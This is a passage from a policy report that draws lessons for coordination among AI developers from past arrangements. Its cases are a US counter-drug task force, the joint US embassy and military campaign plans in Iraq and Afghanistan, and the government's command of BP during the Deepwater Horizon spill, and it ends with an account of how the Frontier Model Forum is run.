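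The strikes have continued. They had killed hundreds of people within a year, according to AP's *After boat strikes, US military expands campaign on land in Latin America* (2026). In August 2026 Southern Command activated a separate headquarters, Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere, with unified command of US military operations in the region. Navy Times' *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal networks* (2026) listed 18 partner nations in the associated coalition. The new headquarters carried out another lethal strike on 27 October, according to *Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere*, a page on DVIDS, the US military's media service. Colombia's position appears to have changed. The US defense secretary announced in August that it had agreed to joint operations on its soil, but Guatemala denied making a similar agreement he announced at the same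 time.

In an older case, Guatemala responded to a broken understanding by withdrawing from joint counter-drug operations. It was running a joint operation with the Key West task force when a smuggler's boat crossed into the neighbouring task force's area. The neighbouring task force seized the boat and 2.4 tonnes of cocaine but refused to let the Guatemalans join the boarding.

Partners can recall the ships they lend but not information that others have already seen, so their main protection is to stop sending more. AI developers that exchange reports about attacks on their models would be in the same position, so they would need to agree in advance on what recipients may do with the reports.

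### What authority and money contributed

The voluntary part of the arrangement includes how many ships an agency lends, how good its staff are and how much it reveals about its informants. All foreign contributions are voluntary as well. The rest depends on the US government:

- **Statute.** Congress allowed the military to support the police, gave the Defense Department the task of detection and funds the agencies' counter-drug work.
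- **Presidential directives.** Ronald Reagan declared drug trafficking a threat to national security in 1986. Clinton ordered the review that led to the interagency task forces and strengthened the White House drug policy office.
- **The national plan.** The task force has sole responsibility for detection and monitoring in its area. US agencies that work with it must give it tactical control of their equipment during operations.
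- **Federal budgets.** The Defense Department pays for the headquarters, and a protected account keeps other offices from spending the task force's money. The White House drug policy office reviews the agencies' budgets, although it cannot force them to cooperate.

Official authority was not enough to make the agencies cooperate. The national plan was in force from 1994, but they left posts empty and withheld intelligence until they saw some benefit in taking part. Persuasion alone probably would not have been enough either, because the agencies were bargaining over how to use a headquarters that the Defense Department already paid for, and none could easily set up a rival. AI developers would have to fund a shared centre themselves and persuade every member to use it.

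The agencies compete for credit and money, but they do not compete for customers as AI developers do. The task force's method is therefore more promising for sharing threat reports than for coordinating the pace of AI development.

The five questions have different answers for the US agencies than for the foreign partner governments, whose position is closer to that of AI companies.

| Question | US agencies | Foreign governments |
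|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | The director settles most operational disputes, usually by consensus. The president is the common superior of the departments. | Nobody can. The governments negotiate or stop cooperating. |
| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | The national plan governs who directs operations but leaves the size of each contribution to the agencies. | Each government is bound only by the agreements and procedures it has accepted. |
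| Who controls the people and equipment? | The owners do, except that the task force directs borrowed ships and aircraft during an operation. | The same division applies, and each government can set its own legal limits. |
| Who can see what the others are doing? | Agencies share a live picture of operations but can protect their informants. | Partners see a version from which the task force has removed sensitive details. |
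| What happens to a participant that leaves? | It loses useful intelligence and credit, and may have to justify its counter-drug budget. | It loses the task force's help but faces no common authority that could make it return. |

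## Iraq and Afghanistan: campaign plans written jointly by embassies and military commands

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US ambassador and the general answered to different departments but signed a common campaign plan. The United States did not repeat CORDS, which had placed a civilian manager inside the military command.

Joint authorship was unusual. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Concept for Unified Action Through Civil-Military Integration* (2009) acknowledged that military planners often start alone and bring in civilians once the plan exists. The civilians then conclude that their contribution hardly matters.

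### The Joint Campaign Plan for Iraq

In January 2007, President George W. Bush decided to send five more combat brigades to Iraq, an increase known as the surge. General David Petraeus took command there on 10 February, when up to 150 bodies a day were being found in Baghdad, according to the National Defense University. Ryan Crocker arrived as ambassador in the spring.

The US embassy and military command in Iraq issued their first joint campaign plan in April 2006. According to GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2008), the plan did not anticipate how far violence between Sunni and Shia Muslims would escalate that year.

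Petraeus and Crocker began by setting up a Joint Strategic Assessment Team of officers, diplomats and outside scholars to reassess the conflict. The team, led by army colonel H. R. McMaster and diplomat David Pearce, concluded that Iraq's communities were fighting one another for power and survival, and that parts of the government had taken sides. Training more Iraqi soldiers would not end such a conflict, and could make it worse if the soldiers served one faction.

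The plan that followed in the summer had political, security, economic and diplomatic lines of effort. Its main emphasis was political, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Joint Campaign Plan* (2007), which drew on messages from Petraeus's spokesman. American troops would first separate the factions and protect civilians, mostly in Baghdad. Officials would then use the calm to help Iraqi leaders agree on how to share power, while the military dealt with groups that refused to negotiate.

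According to Gordon (2007) in the New York Times, the planners wanted security in Baghdad and other local areas by the summer of 2008, and "sustainable security" nationwide a year later. They did not explicitly address troop levels (UPI, *U.S. soldiers seen in Iraq until '09*, 2007). The two signatories could therefore agree on a detailed plan without settling how many troops to keep in Iraq, the question dividing Washington at the time.

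### How Washington checked the Iraq plan

Petraeus, the commanding general, and Crocker, the ambassador, expected to revise the plan as conditions changed. In April 2008 they endorsed a request for staff from several agencies to form a task force that would analyse problems and propose strategies for the plan. A committee of the National Security Council approved the request within weeks, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Petraeus and Crocker relied on Washington to supply the staff they had agreed they needed.

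Congress did most of the review that outsiders could see. It set 18 benchmarks for progress in Iraq, received quarterly reports from the Defense Department, and heard Petraeus and Crocker testify together in September 2007 and April 2008. The public could not easily compare results with the plan's targets because the plan was secret.

GAO's auditors did have access, and they found important omissions. GAO recommended that the Defense and State Departments add three things:

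- **Conditions.** The plan should identify and rank what had to be true in each phase before American troops could leave.
- **Forces.** It should give the number of combat brigades and other units that each phase required.
- **Time.** It should estimate how long the United States would need to reach its final goal and end the military part of the campaign.

GAO also wanted a new overall strategy for the period after July 2008, when the surge was due to end. The departments refused, saying the existing strategy remained valid and the joint plan already guided American efforts. GAO answered that the joint plan was an operational document and could not replace a strategy.

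GAO's *Securing and Stabilizing Iraq* (2010) explains that Congress then required the auditors, through its defence legislation for fiscal year 2010, to check the plan for the three omitted items: conditions, forces and time. Rival companies writing a safety plan would have a similar reason to leave out numbers that could cost them money, such as the test result at which each would delay a model. Without an outside auditor, the public might never learn about the omissions.

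### Fewer attacks but slow political progress

Attacks in Iraq fell from about 180 a day in June 2007 to about 50 in February 2008. They rose again in March and April before dropping to about 45 in May. GAO attributed most of the improvement to additional American troops, local forces such as the Sons of Iraq, and a ceasefire by the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia.

The joint plan did little to bring about any of them. Bush had ordered the surge about six months before the plan appeared, and sheikhs in Anbar province had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in the autumn of 2006. The Mahdi Army's leader declared the ceasefire himself. As a rough comparison, the embassy and the command also had a joint plan in 2006, without a large and lasting increase in troops, and violence got worse.

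The political and economic goals are a better test of joint planning because soldiers could not achieve them alone. Progress on them was slower. By June 2008 the Iraqi parliament had passed laws on amnesty, provincial powers and the return of former members of Saddam Hussein's party to government jobs, but not on sharing oil revenue or disarming militias. Iraq's central ministries spent only 11% of their investment budgets in 2007. These were largely Iraqi decisions, so the slow progress does not show that the Americans coordinated badly.

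In 2007 GAO found that several US agencies were each running their own programmes to train and advise Iraq's ministries. In June 2008 it still saw no integrated strategy for these programmes, though the State Department insisted that it had one. If GAO was right, the plan signed by the ambassador and the general had not stopped agencies from working separately on one of its main civilian tasks.

### The Afghan plan and its five levels

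In April 2009 American leaders in Kabul asked civilian and military planners to write a common plan for Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal took command in June, when the work was well under way. The ambassador, Karl Eikenberry, was a retired general who had commanded US forces in Afghanistan from 2005 to 2007. McChrystal and Eikenberry signed the U.S. Government's *Integrated Civilian-Military Campaign Plan for Support to Afghanistan* (2009) in August.

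The plan had 11 subjects, including elections, access to justice, farming and protection of the population. A working group wrote the strategy for each, with members from the organisations that controlled the relevant staff and money. The planners then set up joint bodies at five levels:

1. **National.** Eikenberry and McChrystal formed a Principals' Group with the final say. Their deputies met in an Executive Working Group, which decided most policy and passed the hardest questions up. The 11 working groups monitored progress and proposed decisions.
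2. **Regional.** The military commander and a senior civilian led an integrated team. A "fusion cell" combined information from civilian, military and international organisations.
3. **Sub-regional.** A brigade commander worked with a civilian counterpart on a plan for several provinces.
4. **Provincial.** Officers, diplomats and aid officials planned together, many of them at a provincial reconstruction team, a small base where civilians lived alongside soldiers.
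5. **District.** A support team carried out most of the work and reported local problems.

Joint boards at each level were supposed to match civilian and military money. Assessments would go up from the districts to the Executive Working Group every three months, and the group could change priorities or move resources. The planners promised to revise the regional sections every six months and review the whole document by July 2010.

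Some provisions required agencies to change how they worked, rather than just listing what they were already doing. All American agriculture officials in Kabul were to join one office, whichever department employed them. One embassy official would oversee all civilian aid, and commanders in the main areas of American operations would each have a civilian counterpart. But many of the teams did not yet exist when the leaders signed the plan.

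None of the new bodies could give orders across the civilian-military divide. The US government stated that the arrangements did not replace existing command relationships. Most American troops in Afghanistan served under the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, and the plan included no claim of authority over them. McChrystal commanded both ISAF and the US forces, so he could pass on the plan's guidance through ISAF's chain of command. An ambassador whose military counterpart commanded only the US forces would have had far less influence over the troops.

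### Eikenberry advises against the troop increase

The planners wrote that many Afghans neither trusted nor respected their government, and that some important groups had become nostalgic for the security and justice of Taliban rule. Global Issues' *U.S. Afghan Campaign Plan Says Key Groups Back Taliban* (2009) judged the plan even gloomier than the assessment McChrystal sent to Washington three weeks later. Yet the planners called a strong partnership with the Afghan government the most important part of their approach.

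The joint plans did not set the number of troops. The embassy requested staff and money through its own channels, and the military reported its needs to the defense secretary and NATO. In ISAF's *Commander's Initial Assessment* (2009), McChrystal attached the joint plan as an annex and promised a separate letter on resources. A small, hand-picked team, almost all graduates of advanced military planning courses, worked out the troop request, according to a study published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education. The broad process that produced the joint plan therefore played little part in setting its most expensive requirement.

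McChrystal asked for about 40,000 more troops. Eikenberry advised against the increase in two secret cables to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in November 2009, less than three months after signing the plan. He argued that President Hamid Karzai was not an adequate partner and that more foreign troops would make Afghans more dependent on the United States. He also doubted that Afghan forces could take over as quickly as the military expected, and wanted a wider study of the options before any decision.

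President Barack Obama announced on 1 December that he would send 30,000 troops. A week later Eikenberry testified to Congress beside McChrystal and supported the decision. McChrystal later said that the embassy had never raised such objections with his team, and that he felt betrayed when the cables leaked.

Eikenberry did not clearly break a promise, because the plan he signed committed him to a way of organising American work in Afghanistan and contained no troop figure. His doubts about Karzai also followed from the plan's own account of the government. But the plan assumed a counterinsurgency campaign with additional resources, and Eikenberry, one of its two authors, had serious doubts about that campaign. If McChrystal's account is correct, months of joint meetings had not brought the disagreement into the open.

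The separate chains of authority had one clear advantage: Eikenberry could send his doubts about the general's request to the secretary of state, and Obama could weigh them before deciding. Under CORDS, a civilian deputy with the same doubts would have reported to the general who had made the request. Two AI companies that disagreed over a safety plan would have no shared superior to weigh their views and decide.

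### Yodsampa's study of coordination in Afghanistan

The fullest evidence on whether joint work made a difference covers the years before the August 2009 plan. Yodsampa's *Coordinating for Results* (2013) examined American reconstruction work from late 2001 to the spring of 2009. She interviewed 133 senior and mid-level officials, including all four US ambassadors of the period, and checked their accounts against documents. She divided the period into four phases according to who led the embassy and the military command, and asked which arrangements preceded successes and failures.

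She defined success as agencies either combining different money, skills or contacts to produce something together, or reinforcing one another's separate efforts. Failure meant that one agency undermined another's work or unknowingly duplicated it.

Early coordination often failed. The military had no joint plan with the civilians, and General Dan McNeill recalled the ambassador telling him, "You're here to fight a war." Special forces carried out raids without informing the embassy, which then had to explain civilian deaths to Karzai. An aid official complained that a provincial governor was disobeying Karzai's order to fly the national flag while American soldiers lived in his compound and paid his militia. An officer there replied that fighting al-Qaeda came first.

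Coordination improved after Washington issued a common plan in September 2003. That autumn Lieutenant General David Barno moved his headquarters into the embassy, about 20 feet from the office of the new ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad. They created a joint planning group and another that combined money from different budgets.

Yodsampa's main examples of success are:

- **The 2004 presidential election.** The UN ran it. American soldiers helped to plan it, moved ballot boxes, set up communications and guarded the outer perimeter, while USAID provided money and hired specialists. About 8.5 million Afghans voted.
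- **Roads.** USAID and the military paid for different stretches of the same route, or one supplied money and the other engineers or guards. One official put the total at about 2,300 kilometres of paved road.
- **Schools.** After consulting the Afghan education ministry, the military paid for buildings and USAID trained teachers and bought supplies.

The same kinds of project failed when people skipped the consultation. A senior officer described visiting a school where villagers were keeping goats. The military had built it without asking civilians or gaining local support.

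### The conditions for success

Yodsampa concluded that agencies coordinated reliably only when their people worked in the same place, or at least met often, and also analysed problems and planned together. In monthly meetings at Bagram Airfield, which began around early 2007, participants discovered that USAID was building a road that would run through an airstrip the military was paying to pave, and they rerouted the road before it got there. USAID also persuaded the military to stop offering free veterinary care in several places, because it was taking customers from Afghan vets whom USAID had trained.

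Someone also had to lead without authority over everyone present. The general at Bagram could not order civilians to attend, so he and embassy officials ran the meetings together. Two civilians from a State Department office later guided joint planning for the provincial teams in eastern Afghanistan. They had run such discussions before and, unlike the participating agencies, had no projects of their own to defend.

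Field staff needed the power to act on what they agreed. A military commander of a provincial team could approve projects of up to $25,000, while USAID's representative usually had to send proposals to Kabul and wait. But the power to approve spending locally did harm when staff had no reason to consult each other. The military and USAID both pressed their staff to spend quickly, and because tours were short, few people had to answer for the results.

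Major General Jason Kamiya corrected this in 2005 by taking away his commanders' power to approve projects. They had to agree on proposals with civilian colleagues before sending them to him. He restored the power several months later, once he thought they had learned to consult. This worked in large part because he had ordinary command over his officers and could order them to listen to people outside the military. An AI company's chief executive could do the same with the company's own staff, but not with a competitor's.

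Yodsampa calls these conditions necessary for consistent results, but one case cannot prove that. The same organisations were learning from experience throughout the eight years, and several conditions changed together. The provincial team in Jalalabad planned jointly and performed well, but it also had unusually senior civilians and strong Afghan leaders in the province. Many judgements of success come from people who took part. Yodsampa does not assess whether better coordination improved the outcome of the war.

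### Did the plans change what agencies did?

Carafano complains that departments tend to agree to do what they are already doing, and that describes much of this history. The Iraq plan added detail to a strategy Bush had already chosen. Both plans left out troop numbers, the largest commitment either leader could have made. An agency could sign either plan and continue most of its existing work.

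Some agencies did change course, though. Without the Bagram meetings, USAID would probably have continued its road project and the military its free veterinary care. Carafano himself describes agencies that "chafed" at a 1990s presidential directive that required them to define a common goal, allocate resources and monitor the results together. Their resentment suggests that the planning did more than record what they already intended to do.

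These examples suggest that regular joint work can reveal conflicts between projects, and that agencies will often adjust when they would lose little by it. There is much weaker evidence that a signed plan can make an organisation give up something it values, which is what joint pacing would require of AI developers.

More money and troops explain part of the improvement, and most of the improvement in Iraqi security. The Afghan plan of 2003 came with an extra $1.76 billion for reconstruction, more than twice what US agencies had spent on reconstruction in the previous two years combined, so it is hard to separate the plan's effect from the budget's. But money alone was not enough. Commanders had plenty of it when they built schools that nobody had asked for, and USAID would not have known about the airstrip even with a larger budget.

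Many of the officials Yodsampa interviewed said coordination simply depended on who held which job. Khalilzad and Barno liked each other from the start and met every day. Their successors, Ronald Neumann and Eikenberry, then still a general, were less close. Eikenberry moved his office out of the embassy, and officials in Washington noticed the distance. Yet he and Neumann agreed to concentrate on roads and electricity, and their staffs produced results in both.

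The Bagram meetings are stronger evidence against the personal explanation. They took place when the ambassador had no direct American military counterpart, and they continued after a new general and headquarters took over in 2008. Good relations between leaders probably make agreement faster and disputes less damaging, but regular procedures helped the work survive a change of people.

The leaders in all these cases had presidential support. Khalilzad had close ties to the White House, and both the president and the defense secretary backed Barno's move into the embassy. Yodsampa's term "leadership without authority" describes the leaders' meetings better than the wider system, in which leaders who lacked authority over each other could still get money and decisions from above.

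### The five questions in Baghdad and Kabul

| Question | Iraq, 2007 plan | Afghanistan, 2009 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | Crocker and Petraeus had to agree. Otherwise the question went to their departments, the National Security Council and the president. | Eikenberry and McChrystal had to agree. Obama decided their dispute over troops. |
| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | The embassy and the command wrote it for their own staff. The Iraqi government was free to act differently. | Joint working groups wrote it for US personnel. It did not direct NATO forces, including Americans under NATO command. |
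| Who controls the people and equipment? | Each organisation kept its own. | Each kept its own and asked for more through separate channels. |
| Who can see what the others are doing? | The two leaders shared information, and GAO could examine the secret plan for Congress. | Joint teams were to share information and send up assessments every three months. |
| What happens to a participant that leaves? | Neither organisation could leave the mission without defying the president. | The same was true. Obama could also replace either leader, and removed McChrystal in June 2010 over remarks to a magazine. |

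Private relief organisations in both countries had no such superior. Many had to appear neutral to work safely, and the U.S. Marine Corps warned its planners that asking these organisations to sign a document would probably be futile. It recommended informal arrangements, meetings on neutral ground and support for work the organisations already intended to do.

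## Deepwater Horizon: a private company inside a government response

The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill is the government case most like the AI industry, because a private company had most of the expertise and equipment. On 20 April an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed for 87 days from BP's Macondo well, which was almost a mile underwater and 45 miles from shore. The US government had legal power over BP, but almost none of its staff knew how to close such a well.

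### Unified command is not unity of command

In US emergency management, unified command means several organisations run a response together. Their representatives agree on objectives and write one plan, but each organisation keeps authority over its own staff, so there is no unity of command.

For an oil spill at sea, the unified command consists of a Coast Guard officer called the federal on-scene coordinator, a coordinator for each affected state, and the "responsible party", the company liable for the spill. They are supposed to agree, but the federal coordinator decides if they cannot, as the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command* explains. The coordinator's final say makes the unified command stronger than a coordinating committee.

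President Obama appointed the commission to investigate the spill. The commission's staff wrote this paper and two others as drafts in the months after the well closed. The papers draw partly on confidential interviews and do not necessarily give the commission's views.

BP had people at almost every level of the command. The first headquarters for the Gulf was in a BP training centre, and the Houston command post was in BP's offices. Coast Guard officers mostly worked beside a BP counterpart, and some reported to a BP employee.

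### What the law required of BP

The government's power over BP came from two laws and a set of regulations:

- **The Clean Water Act** allows the president to direct federal, state and private efforts to remove oil. Presidents have delegated this power, and the Coast Guard uses it at sea.
- **The Oil Pollution Act of 1990** strengthened the earlier law after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska. The responsible company must take part in the clean-up and pay for it, along with certain damages.
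- **The National Contingency Plan**, a set of federal regulations, establishes the unified command. The coordinator can let the company clean up under supervision, but must direct the whole response if the spill substantially threatens public health or welfare.

The government deliberately keeps little clean-up equipment because companies have to arrange and pay for it. By 19 September, BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the response, while the federal spill fund was limited to $1 billion per incident.

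BP and the public both wanted the oil to stop, but BP also had an interest in a low estimate of the flow, which could save it billions of dollars. The civil penalty could reach $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 in cases of gross negligence.

### Thad Allen and unity of effort

Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, became national incident commander at the end of April. Nobody had held the post before, and the regulations contained little about it. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), Allen wrote that one of his main responsibilities was promoting unity of effort across the government, which he compared to turning "a thousand points of light" into a laser beam. He dealt with the cabinet, governors and journalists so that officers in the Gulf could concentrate on the oil.

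Allen also needed the power to give BP orders, which came with his position as head of the Coast Guard. Because he left that position on 25 May, Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, had to delegate the power to him again. Allen acknowledged that he could not otherwise have legally directed the company.

He counted 17 directives he had issued to BP to stop the flow. The commission's staff found that the first directive about BP's plans for controlling the well was apparently issued on 8 July, 11 weeks after the explosion. Until then, the government exercised its authority mainly through the on-scene coordinator, who approved procedures BP had drafted.

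The existing coordinating committee, the National Response Team, did not work as planned. It brings together about 15 federal agencies and was supposed to advise Allen and settle policy disputes. Cabinet members joined its first conference call in place of the regular representatives, and the team ended up preparing briefings for them. Allen created a replacement, the Interagency Solutions Group, with staff from more than 20 agencies and the power to make decisions.

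### Estimating the flow

Official estimates of the flow rose more than sixtyfold between April and August. The National Commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil* traces where each figure came from.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, in barrels a day | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | A figure that apparently came from BP, without supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A government scientist's one-page note |
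| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | The lower limits calculated by a new group of government and outside scientists |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | The group's revised analysis |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Video, sonar and pressure readings |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings taken as the well was closing |

An employee of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) wrote the one-page note to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was far too low. He estimated by eye how fast the oil was leaving the broken pipe and did not include a second leak. Although he called his estimate very rough, it remained the official figure for a month.

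Scientists outside the government came much closer once they had some data. BP released a 30-second video of the main leak on 12 May, and within a day three of these scientists had produced far higher estimates. One of them, Purdue University engineer Steven Wereley, used software to track shapes in the plume. After BP released video of the second leak, he estimated the total flow at about 50,000 barrels a day.

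BP told National Public Radio that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. It had asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to examine the well at the start of May. The work would have included measuring the flow, but BP cancelled it, saying it needed to focus on containment. Measurements that Woods Hole took on 31 May eventually yielded an estimate of 59,200 barrels a day.

The government was also responsible for the confusion. By 23 April the Coast Guard had worst-case figures of 64,000–110,000 barrels a day. It did not publish them, though it insists that it planned the clean-up around a worst case. The commission's staff heard that the White House budget office had refused to let NOAA release its own worst-case models.

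The low estimates may have done more harm to the effort to close the well. In late May BP attempted a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to push the oil back down. A BP vice-president later said that this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. The top kill failed, and BP concluded that mud had probably escaped through damaged parts of the well, which made closing it from above seem too dangerous. Several government scientists have since said that the top kill more likely failed because the flow was too strong. If they are right, better measurements could have led BP to try a cap sooner.

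The government's final estimate of the oil released was 4.9 million barrels, which BP said was 20–50% too high. In 2015 a federal judge put the total at 4 million.

### The order to cut dispersant use

Dispersants are chemicals that break oil into small droplets, which can keep some of it from reaching the coast. Responders sprayed about 169,000 gallons in one week in early May, compared with about 5,500 gallons after the Exxon Valdez spill, according to commission text archived by IADC, the drilling contractors' association. BP also proposed injecting them at the wellhead. Nobody had used dispersants that deep, and no federal agency had studied the effects.

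BP had a possible financial motive for using dispersants, because damage from dispersed oil is harder to document than damage from oil on birds and beaches. Coast Guard officers had their own reason to favour dispersants, which many considered a powerful way to protect the shore. Regional planners had approved surface spraying in advance.

As public concern grew, Lisa Jackson, who led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took over these decisions from the regional committee. On 20 May the EPA told BP to find a less toxic product. BP replied that no available alternative was clearly better and continued using the same brand, Corexit. The EPA later ran its own tests and found that Corexit was about as toxic as the other products.

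On 26 May the EPA and the Coast Guard ordered BP to cut its total use of dispersant by 75% from the peak. They also ordered it to stop spraying dispersant on the surface except in rare cases, which required the Coast Guard's permission. BP then asked for permission repeatedly. Edward Markey, a member of Congress who investigated the spill, counted 74 exemptions in 48 days.

Total dispersant use still fell by around 70%, according to the EPA, so the order had a large effect. BP didn't defy it, since the order allowed exemptions and the Coast Guard granted them. But the officials who decided on exemptions relied on BP's operation and shared its view of dispersants. Responders used 1.8 million gallons of dispersant over the whole spill, according to the National Academies' *Oil Spill Response Technologies*.

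Allen later criticised the government's handling of dispersants. He thought an interagency group should have compared the harm they might do at sea with the harm oil would do on shore.

### Government scientists and the decision to close the well

At first, federal officials could do little more than check BP's procedures for safety hazards. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five employees overseeing the work in Houston. One of them missed more than half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior officials asked two of the agency's staff what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company, according to the National Commission's *Stopping the Spill*.

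On 10 May Obama told Steven Chu, the energy secretary and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to assemble a team of scientists. They had no formal position in the command, and many had to learn about deepwater wells. BP answered their questions but did not volunteer information, so the scientists had to know what to ask.

After the top kill failed on 28 May, BP's engineers met privately to work out why. A Coast Guard admiral and a regional director of the drilling regulator walked in and said they had a right to be there. On 19 June, the on-scene coordinator formally required BP to submit each containment decision for government review before acting on it.

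By then BP was preparing a capping stack, a set of valves that could close the top of the well. The danger was that oil might escape sideways through damaged parts of the well and rise through the seabed, where it would be almost impossible to contain. Government scientists and BP dealt with this risk in several steps:

1. **Estimating the danger.** The scientists assumed that the well was damaged and calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape before oil reached the seabed. BP initially preferred a more optimistic estimate but appears to have accepted theirs.
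2. **Better instruments.** The government pressed BP to install two new pressure sensors, accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch. The existing sensor could be wrong by 400.
3. **Limited permission.** On 9 July Allen allowed BP to install the stack but not to close it. BP finished the installation by 12 July.
4. **A challenge from competitors.** On 13 July, about two hours before BP was due to begin a test closure, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for 24 hours. Outside experts reviewed the risks overnight and judged them manageable.
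5. **Closure.** Allen approved a test of 6 to 48 hours, with continuous monitoring. BP closed the valves on 15 July. The pressure was about 2,000 pounds per square inch lower than expected, which could have meant a leak, but the scientists concluded that the reservoir had lost pressure during the spill. The well stayed shut.

BP filled the well with mud and cement in early August. Allen declared it dead on 19 September, after cement pumped through a relief well had sealed the bottom.

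McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012), who had helped run the review of BP's proposals, wrote in *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* that it made the proposals more transparent and gave the government confidence that experts had examined them thoroughly. BP's vice-president of engineering complained that the scientists had slowed the work. Staff from the government's laboratories said Chu's advisers had improved the assessment of BP's plans but had also made laboratory staff pursue unhelpful ideas, such as interpreting readings from a pressure gauge that had probably frozen.

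The blog Bud's Offshore Energy makes a more serious criticism, arguing that Chu stopped the top kill over the objections of BP's engineers and prolonged the spill by 48 days. BP executives and members of Chu's team told the commission's staff that both sides had agreed to stop after the third attempt. The later closure showed that the well was strong enough to hold the pressure, which supports part of the criticism but does not prove that more mud would have stopped the flow.

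Exxon and Shell had useful expertise because they drilled similar wells, but BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed. An industry participant said that companies worried about the legal consequences of giving advice and that he rarely saw confidential data. AI developers would probably have similar worries about reviewing one another's models in an emergency.

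### Public distrust and the fight over boom

Many people believed BP was in charge. They saw its video of the leak, its contractors on the beaches and its executives at joint press conferences with the Coast Guard. When a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner" in late April, Napolitano corrected her in public. Allen later began giving daily briefings without the company.

Allen called the result the "political and social nullification" of the National Contingency Plan, meaning that the public and many officials did not accept the role the law gave BP. He had suggested that an independent person could approve spending on a company's behalf in future spills, but decided against recommending it because he thought the existing rules were sound.

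State and local leaders also resisted federal control. After a hurricane, they lead the response and the federal government supports them, but in an oil spill the federal coordinator is in charge. Gulf state governors took over from their experienced spill coordinators. In Louisiana, every decision then had to go through the governor's office, which slowed the work. State officials had signed the regional response plans, but some did not know what was in them, and one official who was shown a plan reportedly denied signing it.

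The worst disputes concerned boom, the floating barriers that hold back oil. Every state wanted its whole coastline protected, and responders laid boom in places where strong currents made it useless. Some local leaders forbade the Coast Guard to take equipment out of their areas. On 5 May, BP made coordination harder by giving Florida, Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana $25 million each outside the unified command. States and local governments used some of the money to buy boom, which left less for the federal responders. Relations improved after the Coast Guard sent senior liaison officers to work with local leaders.

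The commission concluded that neither the government nor the industry was prepared for a deepwater blowout, according to text archived in IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*. The Coast Guard's own review reached a similar conclusion. Its executive summary, in the agency's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, identified planning deficiencies and pointed to differences between the rules for oil spills and those for other emergencies. gCaptain's *Review Finds Faults In Coast Guard's Ability To Respond To Crisis* reported that the review also found government and industry had let their investment in preparedness decline over the previous decade.

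### Authority and technical knowledge

For the first several weeks, federal officials could reject BP's plans but had little ability to judge them or suggest better ones. They depended less on BP after they brought in their own scientists, obtained better data and consulted other oil companies, but they still needed BP's ships, underwater robots and engineers to carry out any decision.

Legal authority mattered most when BP and the government disagreed or when time was short. Officials could enter a closed meeting, demand a review and delay a test that BP was ready to begin. BP might have accepted some of this voluntarily, because it faced enormous liabilities and public anger, but it also knew that the government could order it to comply.

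The government's power over AI developers is much less settled than its power over BP was. Without a similar authority, competing developers would need to agree before an emergency on who could see their data and who could order a delay. Their common interest would also be weaker. BP and the government both wanted the oil to stop, but a developer might profit from continuing work that others wanted it to slow.

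### The five questions in the Gulf

| Question | BP | State and local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a dispute? | The on-scene coordinator could. Allen could too, once he had the delegated power. | The coordinator had the final say in law, but often gave way to political pressure. |
| Who writes the plan, and whom does it bind? | BP drafted most plans for the well. It needed federal approval to carry them out. | Federal and state officials had prepared regional plans, which many elected leaders did not know or accept. |
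| Who controls the people and equipment? | BP supplied the ships, robots and contractors, and federal officials could direct their use. | They controlled their own staff and the boom they bought. |
| Who can see what the others are doing? | BP had the best view of the well. Officials had to ask for data and later required BP to submit its plans. | Governors joined daily calls with federal officials. Local leaders had less contact until the liaison officers arrived. |
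| What happens to a participant that leaves? | BP could not lawfully withdraw and would still have had to pay. | They could act on their own at little cost, although some projects needed federal permits. |

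## The Frontier Model Forum and cross-company testing

AI developers already have a body that resembles a coordinating committee. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Unlike the unified command in the Gulf of Mexico, the Forum has no government officer to settle disagreements among members. Some members have gone further than a committee normally does, by testing a rival's models or letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

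### How the Forum works

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit business association. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research, and helps companies exchange information with one another and with governments and researchers. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and does not lobby.

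The founders originally planned an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. In its current account of its governance, the Forum mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six companies. Most worked in policy or public affairs; Anthropic's, for example, was its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's was its head of national security policy. They would probably have to consult the managers of research and products before promising to delay a model. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in fiscal year 2025, up from $2 million the year before, but still far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

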